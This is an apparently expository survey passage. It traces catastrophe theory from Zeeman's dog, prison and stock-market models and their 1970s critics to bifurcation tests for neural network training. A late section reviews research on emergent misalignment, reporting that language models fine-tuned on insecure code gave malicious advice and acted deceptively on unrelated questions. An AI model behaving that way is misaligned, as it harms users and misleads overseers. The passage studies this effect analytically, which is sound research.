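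An experimenter could in principle check several consequences. An enraged dog that grows steadily more frightened should keep attacking and then suddenly flee, while a frightened dog that grows angrier should switch from fleeing to attacking at a different point. Near the cusp, the gap between the two switching points should grow as the 3/2 power of the splitting factor, so doubling that factor should make the gap about 2.8 times as wide.

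It is much harder to say what result would have refuted the choice of rage and fear as controls. Neither has a unit, so if the gap between the two switching points had the wrong width, the scale could be blamed. Bared teeth measure the rage, but snarling is also a point on the behaviour axis, so the control and the state overlap. If both switches happened at the same point, Maxwell's convention would account for it. If some dogs stayed neutral, a larger catastrophe could be used to fit them. Zeeman did this in a similar model of war. The cusp leaves no room for compromise when threat and cost are both high, so to allow for a party that favours negotiation, he replaced it with the butterfly, which has two more controls and a third stable state.

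His model of territorial fish is easier to test, because its controls are the size of an intruder and the distance from the nest, which can both be measured with a ruler. If the model is right, a fish fleeing home should turn to fight closer to the nest than the point where a fish chasing an intruder gives up. Both distances should also shrink as the intruder gets larger. Observations could contradict either prediction, but two behavioural thresholds, as in the thermostat, would produce the first without a cusp.

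Zeeman first modelled the stock exchange in 1974. The state in his model is the rate at which the price index rises or falls, and the normal factor is excess demand for stock. The splitting factor, which he admitted was harder to identify, might be the amount of stock that speculators hold compared with long-term investors. Later writers call the speculators chartists, because they buy when prices have been rising, and the investors fundamentalists, because they buy when they judge a stock to be underpriced. A crash happens when some event lowers demand past the fold while speculators hold a large share of the stock. The market then drops from the rising sheet of the cusp surface to the falling one.

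Markets rarely recover as suddenly as they crash, so Zeeman added feedback to his model. Falling prices drive speculators away, which moves the market to the part of the surface without a fold, where the index can recover smoothly. Long-term investors return first, then speculators, and the cycle begins again.

The model makes testable predictions. Crashes should be worse when speculators hold more of the market, and a market without speculators should not crash. But testing the choice of controls requires measuring them independently of the index, and Zeeman gave no way to do that for excess demand. Trading records don't show it directly, since every share bought is also a share sold. Inferring it from price movements is not an independent measurement, because those movements are the state that the control is meant to explain. The slow recovery does not test the model either, because Zeeman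 introduced the feedback to explain it.

### The objections of 1977 and 1978

The most persistent critics were two mathematicians, Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler. They published an attack in *Nature* in 1977 and several longer papers, including the hundred-page *Catastrophe theory as applied to the social and biological sciences* (1978). Their standard was strict. In *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study* (1976), Sussmann described his view of science as Popperian, meaning that a scientific theory must risk refutation, and for that reason set aside nearly all of Thom's applied work.

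The most damaging charge in Sussmann and Zahler's *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978) is that the models assume what they are meant to explain. One example is Isnard and Zeeman's model of war. In Zeeman's 1976 version, the controls are the threat to a nation and the cost of fighting, and the government keeps adjusting its policy to gain support. When threat and cost are both high, opinion splits into a camp for attack and a camp for surrender. The model produces a sudden declaration of war, but so would any model in which the government climbs towards the nearest peak of opinion and the peak it is on disappears. Sussmann and Zahler concluded that such models merely restate the fact that discontinuities exist and use no deep mathematics, and that simpler tools would serve better.

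They also called Thom's theorem uninformative for applications. The theorem doesn't specify the change of variables or the critical point, so a modeller can fit a few observations with many different choices of both.

Zeeman and four colleagues modelled the 1972 disturbances at Gartree Prison in England using a cusp with alienation and tension as its controls. According to Rosser, they measured alienation by adding punishments to segregation, and tension by adding sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. But nothing fixes how many welfare visits equal one case of sickness, so the modellers were free to choose. Counting each visit twice, or treating sickness as a sign of alienation, would move the data points relative to the cusp. Rosser defends catastrophe theory in general but accepts most of the criticism of this study.

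In a related objection, Sussmann and Zahler argued that any surface can be fitted to a set of points, so a good fit in one region cannot confirm a shape elsewhere. Rosser answers that this would rule out every nonlinear statistical model. He is right about the general form of the argument, but catastrophe theorists had a particular reason to be careful. They justified using a cusp with a theorem that applies only locally, yet most of their diagrams covered the full range of behaviour, from complete calm to open war.

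Catastrophe theory also assumes that a system has a potential, and many systems have none. In a predator-prey system, for example, more prey helps the predators while more predators harm the prey, so the interaction lacks the symmetry that a potential requires. The economist Yves Balasko, who had applied the theory to markets, eventually sided with the critics because economic models rarely have a potential.

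Centre-manifold reduction removes part of this objection. A system reduced to one variable always has a potential, because any smooth rate of change in one variable is minus the slope of some curve. Folds and cusps therefore occur in systems that have no potential overall. But before using that fact, a modeller must know that the nearby bifurcation is a fold or cusp rather than, for instance, a Hopf bifurcation, which cannot be reduced to one variable. Either the equations or good enough data can show this, but Zeeman's models of dogs, prisons and wars had neither.

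John Guckenheimer, a specialist in dynamical systems, objected as early as 1973 to using time as a control. An equilibrium is where the state would settle if the controls stayed fixed, and time does not stay fixed. Thom replied that the catastrophe can be embedded in a larger system that includes time, and that this is harmless if the larger system crosses the set of critical parameter values without being tangent to it. Rosser adds that this condition is very difficult to establish in practice.

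Stephen Smale, another leading figure in dynamical systems, had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman in the early 1970s. Smale (1978) reviewed Zeeman's collected papers for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* and was critical of the importance claimed for the theory in the social sciences. His criticism carried weight because he knew both the field and the theory's proponents.

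### Replies and Rosser's reassessment

Zeeman had conceded some of this before the attacks began. In 1976 he called his models of animal and human behaviour phenomenological, said they did not yet explain the behaviour, and wrote that only experiments over the coming decade could show the method's worth. He also reported that embryology experiments by J. Cooke and by T. Elsdale already appeared to confirm some of his predictions.

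Other defenders disputed the critics' accuracy. In the notes to *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, Poston (1978) referred readers to letters in *Nature* that had pointed out many errors and misquotations in the 1977 attack. Poston also complained that Sussmann and Zahler had criticised a catastrophe model of how proteins lose their folded shape without knowing of two further papers in which its creators dealt with the genuine objections. *Nature* also printed letters supporting the theory, including one from Guckenheimer, who had criticised its misuse. These replies defend particular models in the natural sciences but do little to support the prison and war models.

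Unlike Zeeman, Thom accepted by 1983 that the critics were essentially right about the models' practical inadequacy, and he defended the theory as a way of understanding and classifying. Deakin later defended it similarly, arguing that biology and the social sciences involve too many interacting variables for predictive models that are both simple and accurate, so these fields will have to use mathematics in something like Thom's way. Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, also grants that the practical results were limited and locates the theory's value in its philosophy. This defence may well succeed on its own terms, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know which parameter to change.

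Rosser makes the strongest case that the rejection of catastrophe theory went too far, at least in economics. Sussmann and Zahler had called Zeeman's stock exchange model unscientific because its chartists lacked rational expectations, meaning that they did not make the best use of available information. In 1977 many financial economists would have agreed. Ten years later the Dow Jones index lost 22% in a day, and models that combine trend-followers with other kinds of trader have since become common. E. Roy Weintraub, a historian of economics, objected in 1983 that Zeeman's chartists would need upward-sloping demand curves. Rosser replies that a rising price instead shifts the chartists' whole demand curve outwards.

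Rosser shows that these were poor reasons for rejecting the model, but the later evidence supports its economics more than its geometry. The idea that stability depends on the balance between two kinds of trader returned to favour, though Rosser acknowledges that few of the newer models use catastrophe theory explicitly. Rosser also extended Zeeman's model to a butterfly catastrophe to account for the gradual decline that often comes between a market's peak and its crash, as it did between August and October 1987. The extension may be correct, but because the controls were added after seeing the data, its agreement with the data is weaker evidence for the model.

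### Buckling, caustics and boiling

Catastrophe theory fared much better in mechanics and optics, as even Sussmann and Zahler acknowledged. Zeeman's cardboard machine, a pivoted disc held by two rubber bands, jumps at positions one can calculate from the tension in the bands. Elastic beams had been understood since Euler's work in the eighteenth century. In a beam, compression is the splitting factor and load is the normal factor, and both follow from the beam's energy.

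A simple arch makes the calculation short. Join two rigid rods of unit length with a hinge, and add a spring of stiffness k that tries to keep them in line. Push the outer ends together with force P, and put a load W on the hinge. If each rod tilts upwards by an angle θ, the energy is

V(θ) = 2kθ² − 2P(1 − cos θ) + W sin θ.

The first term is the energy in the spring, the second comes from the work done by the push, and the third is the energy of the raised load. With no load, the straight position becomes unstable at P = 2k, and the rods buckle up or down. For small angles the energy is approximately

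V(θ) ≈ (2k − P)θ² + (P/12)θ⁴ + Wθ,

which is a cusp. At a push 10% above the buckling value, the unloaded arch stands at about 43 degrees. If the load then increases, the arch sinks to about 26 degrees and snaps downwards.

| Push above the buckling value | Snapping load from the full energy | Snapping load from the cusp |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.043k | 0.041k |
| 10% | 0.127k | 0.114k |
| 20% | 0.384k | 0.308k |

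An engineer can measure k separately and calculate the snapping load before placing any weight on the arch. The table also shows how local the cusp approximation is, with an error of about 5% in the first row and 20% in the last. The engineer can see this error grow and stop using the approximation because the full equation is known, but a modeller who has only the cusp can't.

Caustics are the bright lines that form where a curved surface focuses light, such as the pointed curve on the surface of a cup of coffee. The potential here is the length of the light's path, the controls are the coordinates of the point where the light arrives, and the state variable marks where on the cup's wall the ray was reflected. Light follows paths of stationary length, which can be maxima as well as minima, so it does not descend the potential towards a minimum. It follows from geometry that, for parallel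 light in a round cup, the point of the cusp lies halfway between the centre and the wall. Zeeman reports Thom's result that stationary caustics can have only three kinds of singular point. Zeeman also reports that the physicist Michael Berry used the umbilic forms to predict new results on caustics and fluid flow, and confirmed them by experiment.

A catastrophe model derived from known equations can still give wrong numbers if those equations are approximate. Zeeman rewrote van der Waals's equation for liquids and gases as a cusp, with temperature and pressure as controls and density as the state. The cusp correctly describes the arrangement of the phases, including a critical point beyond which liquid and gas are no longer distinct. But it wrongly implies that, just below the critical temperature, the difference in density between them grows as the square root of the distance from that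 temperature. Measurements show that it grows approximately as the cube root. The prediction is wrong because van der Waals's equation ignores the large random fluctuations that occur near the critical point.

### Fitting cusps to noisy data

One of the critics' complaints was that nobody had a statistical theory for testing these models on real data. Loren Cobb began to supply one in 1978 by adding random noise to the cusp. If the noise has unit strength (in suitable units) and the controls change slowly compared with the state, the state y has a stable probability distribution proportional to

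exp(−y⁴/4 + ay²/2 + by).

This distribution has two peaks in exactly the region where the noiseless cusp has two valleys. With a = 1 and b = 0, the peaks are only 28% higher than the dip between them, whereas with a = 3 they are more than nine times as high. Detecting a weak cusp therefore takes a lot of data. The distribution also depends only on the current controls, so fitting it tests for two modes of behaviour but not for hysteresis.

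Researchers usually have several measured variables and don't know which control each one belongs to. They let both a and b be weighted sums of all the variables, and choose the weights that make the data most probable. This improves on the prison study, where Zeeman and his colleagues chose the weights themselves, but researchers still have to choose which variables to measure.

Barunik and Vosvrda (2009), in *Can a stochastic cusp catastrophe model explain stock market crashes?*, applied the method to Zeeman's model of the stock exchange. The state variable was the daily return on the S&P 500. They represented chartists by the ratio of put to call options, which reflects speculative sentiment, and fundamentalists by measures such as the change in trading volume. They expected the cusp to do well on the crash of October 1987, which they attributed to the market's internal dynamics, and badly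 on the fall of September 2001, which followed a terrorist attack. They compared it with a linear regression and with a logistic curve, which can rise steeply but never jumps. The cusp did better than both for 1987, when the distribution of returns had two peaks, and worse than both for 2001.

This is a much better test than anything from the 1970s, because the cusp model could have failed and in one case did. But the explanation still came after the event. Standard financial models allow the market's volatility to change over time. Neither rival model did, and one that did might have accounted for some of what the cusp captured in 1987.

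According to Rosser, psychologists stayed more open to catastrophe theory than most other researchers, and the psychologist Stephen Guastello promoted a simpler way to fit it. His method takes two measurements of the state and uses regression to explain the change between them, with the cube of the first measurement among the predictors. A cusp implies a negative coefficient on that cube, but pure noise also produces one. If the two measurements are independent draws from the same normal distribution, a high first value is usually followed by a lower one, and the cube alone accounts for 30% of the variance in the change. The first measurement without the cube accounts for 50%, so researchers can catch the mistake by comparing the fit with that of a linear model.

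Some measures of fit also overstate how well the cusp fits the data. One convention, which Barunik and Vosvrda treat only as a supplementary check, compares each observation with whichever of the two predicted peaks lies on its side of the dip. The prediction therefore depends partly on the observation itself. Someone allowed to choose between −0.8 and +0.8 after seeing each draw from a standard bell curve would appear to explain 64% of the variance, without knowing anything about the draws in advance. Guastello criticised another method, GEMCAT, for having so many parameters that it was prone to find cusps that were not there. The support for many cusps reported in psychology therefore depends heavily on the fitting method.

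Ecologists have learned to be careful with Zeeman's five marks. *Cusps and butterflies*, a study of marine communities, proposes that rockweeds and mussels in the Gulf of Maine fit a cusp model, but warns that noise can remove hysteresis and divergence. It adds that slow recovery from disturbances, often taken as a sign of an approaching fold, also occurs in systems that change smoothly.

The most convincing modern use of fitted landscapes is in the study of how cells develop, Thom's original subject. Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues (2022), in *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics during cell fate transitions*, exposed mouse stem cells to different combinations of chemical signals and measured what proportion became each type of cell. They fitted a landscape whose valleys represent cell types and whose shape depends on the signals, and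 it accurately predicted the outcomes of signal treatments left out of the fit. In one of the landscape's two kinds of decision, the signals redirect the route out of a valley from one cell type to another without destroying either destination. This is a global bifurcation, which is not one of Thom's seven forms, so a researcher who considered only those forms would have missed it.

### What the sound applications had in common

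Four conditions separate the applications that lasted from those that did not.

- **Derived controls.** The push and the load appear in the arch's energy, and the biologists set the chemical signals themselves. Rage and alienation were names for whatever the modeller decided to measure. Researchers who study neural networks start with an advantage here, because they know the equations.
- **A measured state.** The angle of an arch and the proportion of cells of each type have scales that do not depend on the controls. A dog's snarl served as evidence for both.
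- **Numbers stated in advance.** The snapping load and the held-out cell proportions could have turned out wrong. The existence of a jump could not, since it was the reason for building the model.
- **A comparison with rivals.** A cusp should predict better than a smooth but steep curve, and better than a simple rule with two thresholds. The 1987 crash passed the first of these comparisons, and Guastello's regression shows how easily a cusp can seem to succeed when nobody makes one.

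## Does a sudden change in behaviour show that a bifurcation has occurred?

Catastrophe theorists too rarely compared the cusp with a smooth but steep curve, which is also the main alternative explanation for sudden changes in neural networks. The output of an ordinary forward pass varies smoothly with the weights, but a strict scoring rule can make gradual improvement look like a jump. Even in a recurrent network, the loss can fall abruptly without any stable state appearing, vanishing or losing stability. A plot of the jump is therefore not enough to show that a bifurcation has occurred.

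### Jumps that come from the score

Suppose a language model must get 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) right in a row to answer a question. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵⁰. As p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the success rate rises from 0.5% to 60%. Raising p by 0.001 adds about 0.03 percentage points to the success rate near p = 0.90 and about 3 near p = 0.99. The logarithm of the success rate, 50 log p, rises at a nearly constant rate over the same range.

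Pass marks have a similar effect. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass-or-fail score jumps when a steadily rising quantity crosses the pass mark, however small the step. In the paper's trained models, scores that required several parts of an answer to be right at once jumped, while scores for a single part rose gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that averaging over easy and hard questions can also produce a threshold that is absent from the separate groups.

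These points were central to a debate about "emergent abilities". In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that language models suddenly gain some abilities as their size and training data increase (reviewed in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025). In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the choice of score, and that continuous scores for the same tasks improved smoothly. Du and colleagues then plotted ability against the loss reached in pre-training, a model's initial training on general text, and found that some abilities appear only below a certain loss, even with continuous scores (recounted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

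*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the losses on single examples and in internal activations during one training run. We don't yet know which of these transitions reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. For instance, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training, so the change is unlikely to be an artefact of one score. But one steep, smooth change in the weights could move all of these measures together, and none of them measures stability.

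A real and rapid reorganisation can also be smooth. Physicists call this a crossover, and *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes one in a simplified transformer that learns to copy earlier parts of its input. As the amount of training data grows, the model first undergoes a true transition to averaging over the input, then, with still more data, shifts from averaging to copying. This second change can look sharp in experiments and visibly lower the loss, but in the theory it remains smooth even as the system becomes infinitely large.

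A further problem with plots of ability against model size is that each point comes from a separately trained network. There is no single state to follow as the size changes, so we cannot check whether that state lost its stability.

### Four tests for a bifurcation

The settled output alone is not enough to show that a bifurcation has occurred, as two one-variable systems illustrate. The first is the earlier one-neuron network with w = 2, which follows x → tanh(2x + b). The second follows x → 0.5x + 0.5 tanh(20b) and always settles at tanh(20b), a steep but smooth function of b. If every run starts near x = 0, the first system settles at about −0.97 for b = −0.1 and +0.97 for b = 0.1, and the second at about −0.96 and +0.96. An experimenter who tried only these two values of b could hardly tell the systems apart.

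Four further measurements can.

1. **Coexisting stable states.** Hold b at 0.1 and start one run at x = 1 and another at x = −1. The neuron settles at 0.97 in the first run and −0.95 in the second, while the steep system reaches 0.96 in both.
2. **Hysteresis.** Raise b slowly and then lower it. The neuron switches up at b = 0.533 and down at b = −0.533, while the steep system retraces its path. The sweep must be slow, because any system lags behind a control that moves quickly. As the sweep slows further, a loop caused by lag shrinks to nothing, but the neuron's loop stays about 1.07 wide.
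3. **A multiplier that reaches the unit circle.** The steep system's multiplier is 0.5 at every b. The neuron's upper state has a multiplier of 0.17 at b = 0, which rises to 1 as b falls to −0.533.
4. **Slowing with the predicted exponent.** Near a fold, the gap between the multiplier and 1 should shrink as the square root of the distance to the fold. When the neuron's distance falls from 0.010 to 0.001, the gap falls from 0.163 to 0.053. That is a factor of 3.1, close to the predicted √10, or 3.2.

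As in the vegetation model, a system that has a bifurcation can jump at a different parameter value. In runs that start near zero, the neuron's outcome switches at b = 0, where the starting point passes from one state's basin of attraction to the other's.

Different bifurcations should give different results on these tests. The table assumes that the system is smooth and has no noise, and that the pitchfork and Neimark–Sacker bifurcations are of the continuous type.

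| | Steep curve | Fold | Pitchfork | Neimark–Sacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexisting stable states | No | Yes, if there is another state to jump to | Two, after the bifurcation | No |
| Hysteresis | No | Yes, if the other state has a fold of its own | No | No |
| Critical multiplier | None | +1 | +1 | A complex pair |
| Recovery time when the distance falls tenfold | About the same | 3.2 times as long | 10 times as long | 10 times as long |

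The third test is the most direct because it checks the condition that defines a local bifurcation, but it requires finding the fixed point. The other tests only require restarting the system, moving a control and timing the recovery.

### An abrupt drop in loss beside a fold

*Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of abrupt learning without a bifurcation. It reduces a recurrent network near a fold to one variable, κ, that obeys dκ/dt = r + κ², where r is the combination of weights that sets the distance to the fold. For positive r there is no fixed point, only a slow region, or ghost, where two fixed points used to be. A run that starts at κ = 0 escapes after a time π/(2√r).

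The task was to keep an output off until time T and then turn it on. The loss was the length of time the output was wrong, which was T − π/(2√r) when the output turned on too early. With T = 100, the best value of r is about 0.00025. Dinc and colleagues started training at ten times that value, and the loss stayed high for about 1,500 updates before dropping suddenly. Because r stayed positive throughout, the system never crossed the fold.

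The drop is sudden because the gradient grows as r^(−3/2), so it is about 32 times as large at the best value of r as at the start. By the paper's formulas, half of the initial loss disappears in roughly the last 35 updates.

Learning stopped when r moved too far towards the fold. Once r falls below a quarter of its best value, the output no longer turns on before the trial ends, and the gradient is zero. A large enough learning rate moves r into this region. The largest usable rate is (3π⁴/32)T⁻⁵, so doubling the delay that the network must learn reduces this limit by a factor of 32. Dinc and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 100 neurons whose weight matrix had rank one. At a low learning rate, the loss dropped abruptly and a ghost remained. At a higher rate, the network crossed a fold and its gradient almost vanished.

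The time to pass the ghost grows as r^(−1/2), so this system would satisfy the fourth test without having crossed a bifurcation. Slowing shows that a fold is near, but one of the other tests is needed to show which side of it the system is on. In this example, the fold's normal form explains the abrupt learning even though no bifurcation occurs.

### Loss jumps in recurrent ReLU networks

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether loss jumps are linked to bifurcations. Doya pointed out in 1992 that training can push even a single-unit network across a fold bifurcation, which makes the loss jump and may make the target unreachable. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, Ribeiro and colleagues later looked for a connection between bifurcations and jumps in performance and did not find one. Eisenmann and colleagues' own work provides the most direct evidence for the connection.

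Their theorems, described earlier, tie particular bifurcations of recurrent ReLU networks to exploding or vanishing gradients. To check whether these bifurcations happen in training, they needed to locate a network's fixed points and cycles. Their algorithm, SCYFI, uses the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear as long as the same units stay on. It guesses which units are on at each step of a cycle, solves the resulting linear equations, and checks whether the solution has the same units on. If it doesn't, SCYFI uses the solution's pattern of on and off units as the next guess.

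A network with one unit shows how this works:

z → 0.5z + 1.5 max(z, 0) + μ.

At μ = −0.1, assuming the unit is off gives z = −0.2, and assuming it is on gives z = 0.1. Both solutions are consistent with their assumptions, so both are fixed points. At μ = 0.1, the same assumptions give z = 0.2 and z = −0.1, which are inconsistent with them, so the network has no fixed point. A bifurcation therefore occurs between these values, at μ = 0, where the two fixed points meet.

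In this example, the stable point has a multiplier of 0.5 all the way to μ = 0, so the dynamics do not slow down before it vanishes. Failing the third or fourth test therefore does not rule out a bifurcation in a ReLU network.

A cycle of length k in a network of M units has about 2^(Mk) possible patterns, too many to check one by one. SCYFI usually needs to try only a small fraction of them, although the evidence for its speed is mostly empirical. Eisenmann and colleagues applied it to a grid of parameter settings, or to successive training updates, and recorded a bifurcation wherever a cycle appeared, vanished or changed stability.

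Eisenmann and colleagues first trained only two parameters of a network to reproduce a 16-step cycle. The bifurcation curves ran along the cliffs in the loss, and the loss jumped when the parameters crossed a curve in both training runs they plotted. They then trained a network with 272 parameters on voltage recordings from a rodent's brain cell. When well trained, it reproduced the cell's spikes with a stable 39-step cycle. The loss jumped several times during training, and they traced the jumps in one stretch to bifurcations. In the case they show in detail, a stable state moved to infinity as its multiplier reached one. The simulated voltage then diverged towards minus infinity, and the network lost what it had learned.

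They also tried to prevent the jumps with generalised teacher forcing, a training method that mixes a share α of the state inferred from the data into the network's own state at each step. This multiplies the network's response to its previous state by 1 − α. If the combined size of the weight matrices is r > 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 keeps (1 − α)r below one, which rules out the runaway bifurcation. In a ten-dimensional network, training without forcing gave several sharp jumps, while training with α = 0.1 gave a smooth loss curve.

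This intervention strengthens the causal claim, but forcing also keeps the network close to the data, which could smooth the loss for other reasons. In the detailed voltage example, the network suddenly loses an ability. Together with the ghost example, this suggests that an upward jump in a recurrent network's loss is a better sign of a bifurcation than a downward jump, though a few small networks are not enough to establish a rule.

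### Memories gained and lost in a Hopfield network

In a Hopfield network, each memory is a stable state, and the network recalls it by settling into that state from a distorted version of the pattern. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) examines how such states form in a network of 81 neurons with 3,240 distinct weights. The network learned without a loss function, using Hebb's rule, under which the weight between two neurons drifts towards the product of their activities. The researchers presented six random patterns in rotation, each for 12 units of time.

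They first noted that a learning network in which neurons and weights evolve together has fixed parameters, so strictly it has no bifurcations. To get around this, they froze the weights at their values at training time t, switched off the input, and found the fixed points of the resulting network. Since t determines all the weights, it can serve as the single control parameter.

| Training time | Change in the frozen network |
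|---|---|
| 6.5 | A pitchfork replaces the one stable state with two |
| 22.88 | Two folds create two more stable states |
| About 35.9 | Four folds create four more |
| 508.9 to 509.0 | Two stable states meet saddles and vanish |
| 522.3 to 522.4 | Two new stable states appear |
| About 6,065, after a switch to new patterns at 6,000 | A memory and its mirror image vanish |

Folds come in pairs because reversing the sign of every neuron turns one fixed point into another. This also helps explain the network's false memories, since a pattern that creates one stable state also creates its mirror image. Before the two states vanished at about 509, their largest eigenvalues approached zero from below, while those of the saddles they met approached zero from above. An eigenvalue reaching zero is the continuous-time counterpart of a multiplier reaching one. The loss at 6,065 is an example of catastrophic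 forgetting, in which training on a new task abruptly destroys what a network learned before.

Essex and colleagues suggest that forgetting happens when the weights cross back over a surface that they crossed when the memory formed. Their three-neuron network has only three weights, so they could plot the whole surface. The weights crossed it outwards at about t = 48, inwards at 52 and outwards again at 79. The network gained two stable states at the first crossing, lost them at the second, and gained two in a new position at the third. For the large network, they computed one three-dimensional slice through one fold surface and saw the path of the weights cross it as two states formed. They acknowledge that they have not shown a return crossing there, so although the folds that destroyed memories are well documented, the claim that the same surfaces had created them is an inference.

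They also criticise earlier work, writing that Haputhanthri and colleagues (2024) redefined a bifurcation as a "qualitative change in the arrangement of the slow-point (attractor) landscape" and detected it by a sudden change in the loss. If a jump in the loss is the criterion, then jumps are bifurcations by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. This definition would wrongly count the sudden drop in the ghost model's loss as a bifurcation, even though r never changes sign. Four of the 2024 researchers, including Dinc, also developed the ghost model.

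### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a much larger change in much larger models. It can appear after fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, usually on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on code with security flaws gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated questions. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not behave this way.

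Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with a rank-one adapter, a very small change to the weights. The adapter keeps a weight matrix W frozen and trains only two vectors, a and b, so the effective matrix is W + s·baᵀ, where s is a fixed scale. According to Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, their main finding was that the model learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, with a transition visible in both the adapter and the model's behaviour.

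The turn was detected by comparing the vector's position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine of the angle between the displacements to those two positions is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed direction.

A sharp turn does not require a bifurcation, however. Gradient descent on the smooth bowl ½(100x² + y²), starting from (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.005, first moves quickly down the steep x direction and then slowly along y. The cosine rises from −0.80 at step 5 to −0.35 at step 8 and is back at −0.96 by step 12. The bowl has one minimum, which is stable throughout. The path turns because x gets close to its minimum before y has moved far, and the same could happen in an adapter.

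The turn also does not reliably accompany the change in behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the rank-one experiment on a model with 14 billion parameters, using risky financial advice as training data. The cosine spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and later phases of training had many peaks and troughs. This comparison is weaker because the misalignment scores cited are labelled as coming from a larger adapter of rank 32.

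Arnold and Lörch (2025) also found a mismatch in timing. According to Truong, they described the model's behaviour with several measures in plain English and found that the behaviour changed well after the size of the gradient had peaked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, add that in Arnold and Lörch's analysis, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and was the last part to deteriorate, after style and persona. The delay is equally compatible with a bifurcation, since a system can linger where a stable state has just vanished, and with a gradual drift that changes the model's answers only once it has gone far enough. Measuring how the delay depends on the strength of the training signal could help distinguish the two, because at a fold this dependence should be an inverse square root.

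Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments cover GPT-4o and 12 open models. Only two of the open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model stayed aligned until step 8 of about 40, and then its alignment deteriorated sharply. But each run had only about eight checkpoints, too few to distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous decline.

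Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if another language model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence, so here too a smooth decline in alignment could produce a sudden rise in the count. The measured rate also depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on the eight questions they selected, but 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance.

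During fine-tuning the weights are the state, so a bifurcation would require a control parameter such as the share of harmful examples in the data. Coexisting stable states would then be two solutions that fit the same narrow data, one broadly misaligned and one not. *Follow the Gradient* cites a 2026 argument that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for better-aligned solutions by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower loss. This is evidence against an equally good, aligned solution that is easy to find, although a different search might find one.

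Another check is to train with different seeds. If there are two stable outcomes, the results should fall into two clusters. For Llama-3.1-70B, Schreiber and Goldstein measured a drop in alignment of 0.99 points out of 10 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Two seeds are too few to tell whether this difference comes from two clusters or from ordinary variation.

Rao and colleagues came closest to a test for hysteresis. They trained a model on risky advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky training, suggesting that its history had changed it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, so most of the apparent history effect came from this mismatch in the data. *Persona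 Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise reports that training on correct code realigns a misaligned model. Reversibility alone doesn't exclude hysteresis, because a system with hysteresis also returns to its earlier state if the control parameter moves back far enough.

The evidence on the four tests is therefore much stronger for the recurrent networks than for language models.

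| Test | Eisenmann and colleagues | Essex and colleagues | Studies of emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexisting stable states | Passed, in a two-unit example | Passed | One search found no aligned alternative |
| Hysteresis | No result | No result | An apparent effect largely disappeared with matched data |
| Critical multiplier | Passed, at a loss jump | Passed, as memories vanished | No result |
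| Predicted exponent | No result | No result | No result |

The multiplier test will be hard to apply to fine-tuning. Each flat direction in the loss already has a multiplier of one, and a large model may have many such directions, so another would be hard to notice. It would be more practical to vary the data. Researchers could raise the share of risky advice in small steps and then lower the share again, training until the behaviour settles at each step. They would keep answers the same length and score alignment on a continuous scale throughout. If there is a fold, the behaviour would switch at different shares on the way up and on the way down, and the gap would remain even with longer training at each step, whereas a steep curve would give the same switching point in both directions.

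## Do normal forms predict what trained networks do?

A normal form identifies the type of a bifurcation, and its coefficients, which are derivatives of the network at the critical point, determine how slowly the state recovers just before the change and how long it lingers just after. Researchers can therefore calculate these times from the trained weights and check them by running the network. Two studies from the second half of 2026 did this with transformers running in a loop, and both found that the calculated and measured times agreed closely. In both studies, however, the researcher chose the control parameter, and it was never a weight.

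### Escape times in looped transformers

In some trials the evidence disappeared partway through, so Kim's looped transformers had to hold their answers without it. The loss also penalised internal states that kept changing, but it did not specify a fixed point, a bifurcation or a number of iterations.

A network that can hold either answer has two stable states when the evidence is near zero. As positive evidence grows, the "negative" state becomes the wrong answer, and Kim tracked what happened to it. In a fold network, this state disappears through a fold bifurcation, which Kim located by solving for a fixed point where the derivative matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly one. A network counted as Neimark–Sacker only if this search found no fold, the fixed point persisted, and a complex pair of eigenvalues crossed the unit circle. In a "rigid" network, both states survived at every evidence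 level tested, and a "monostable" network had only one stable state.

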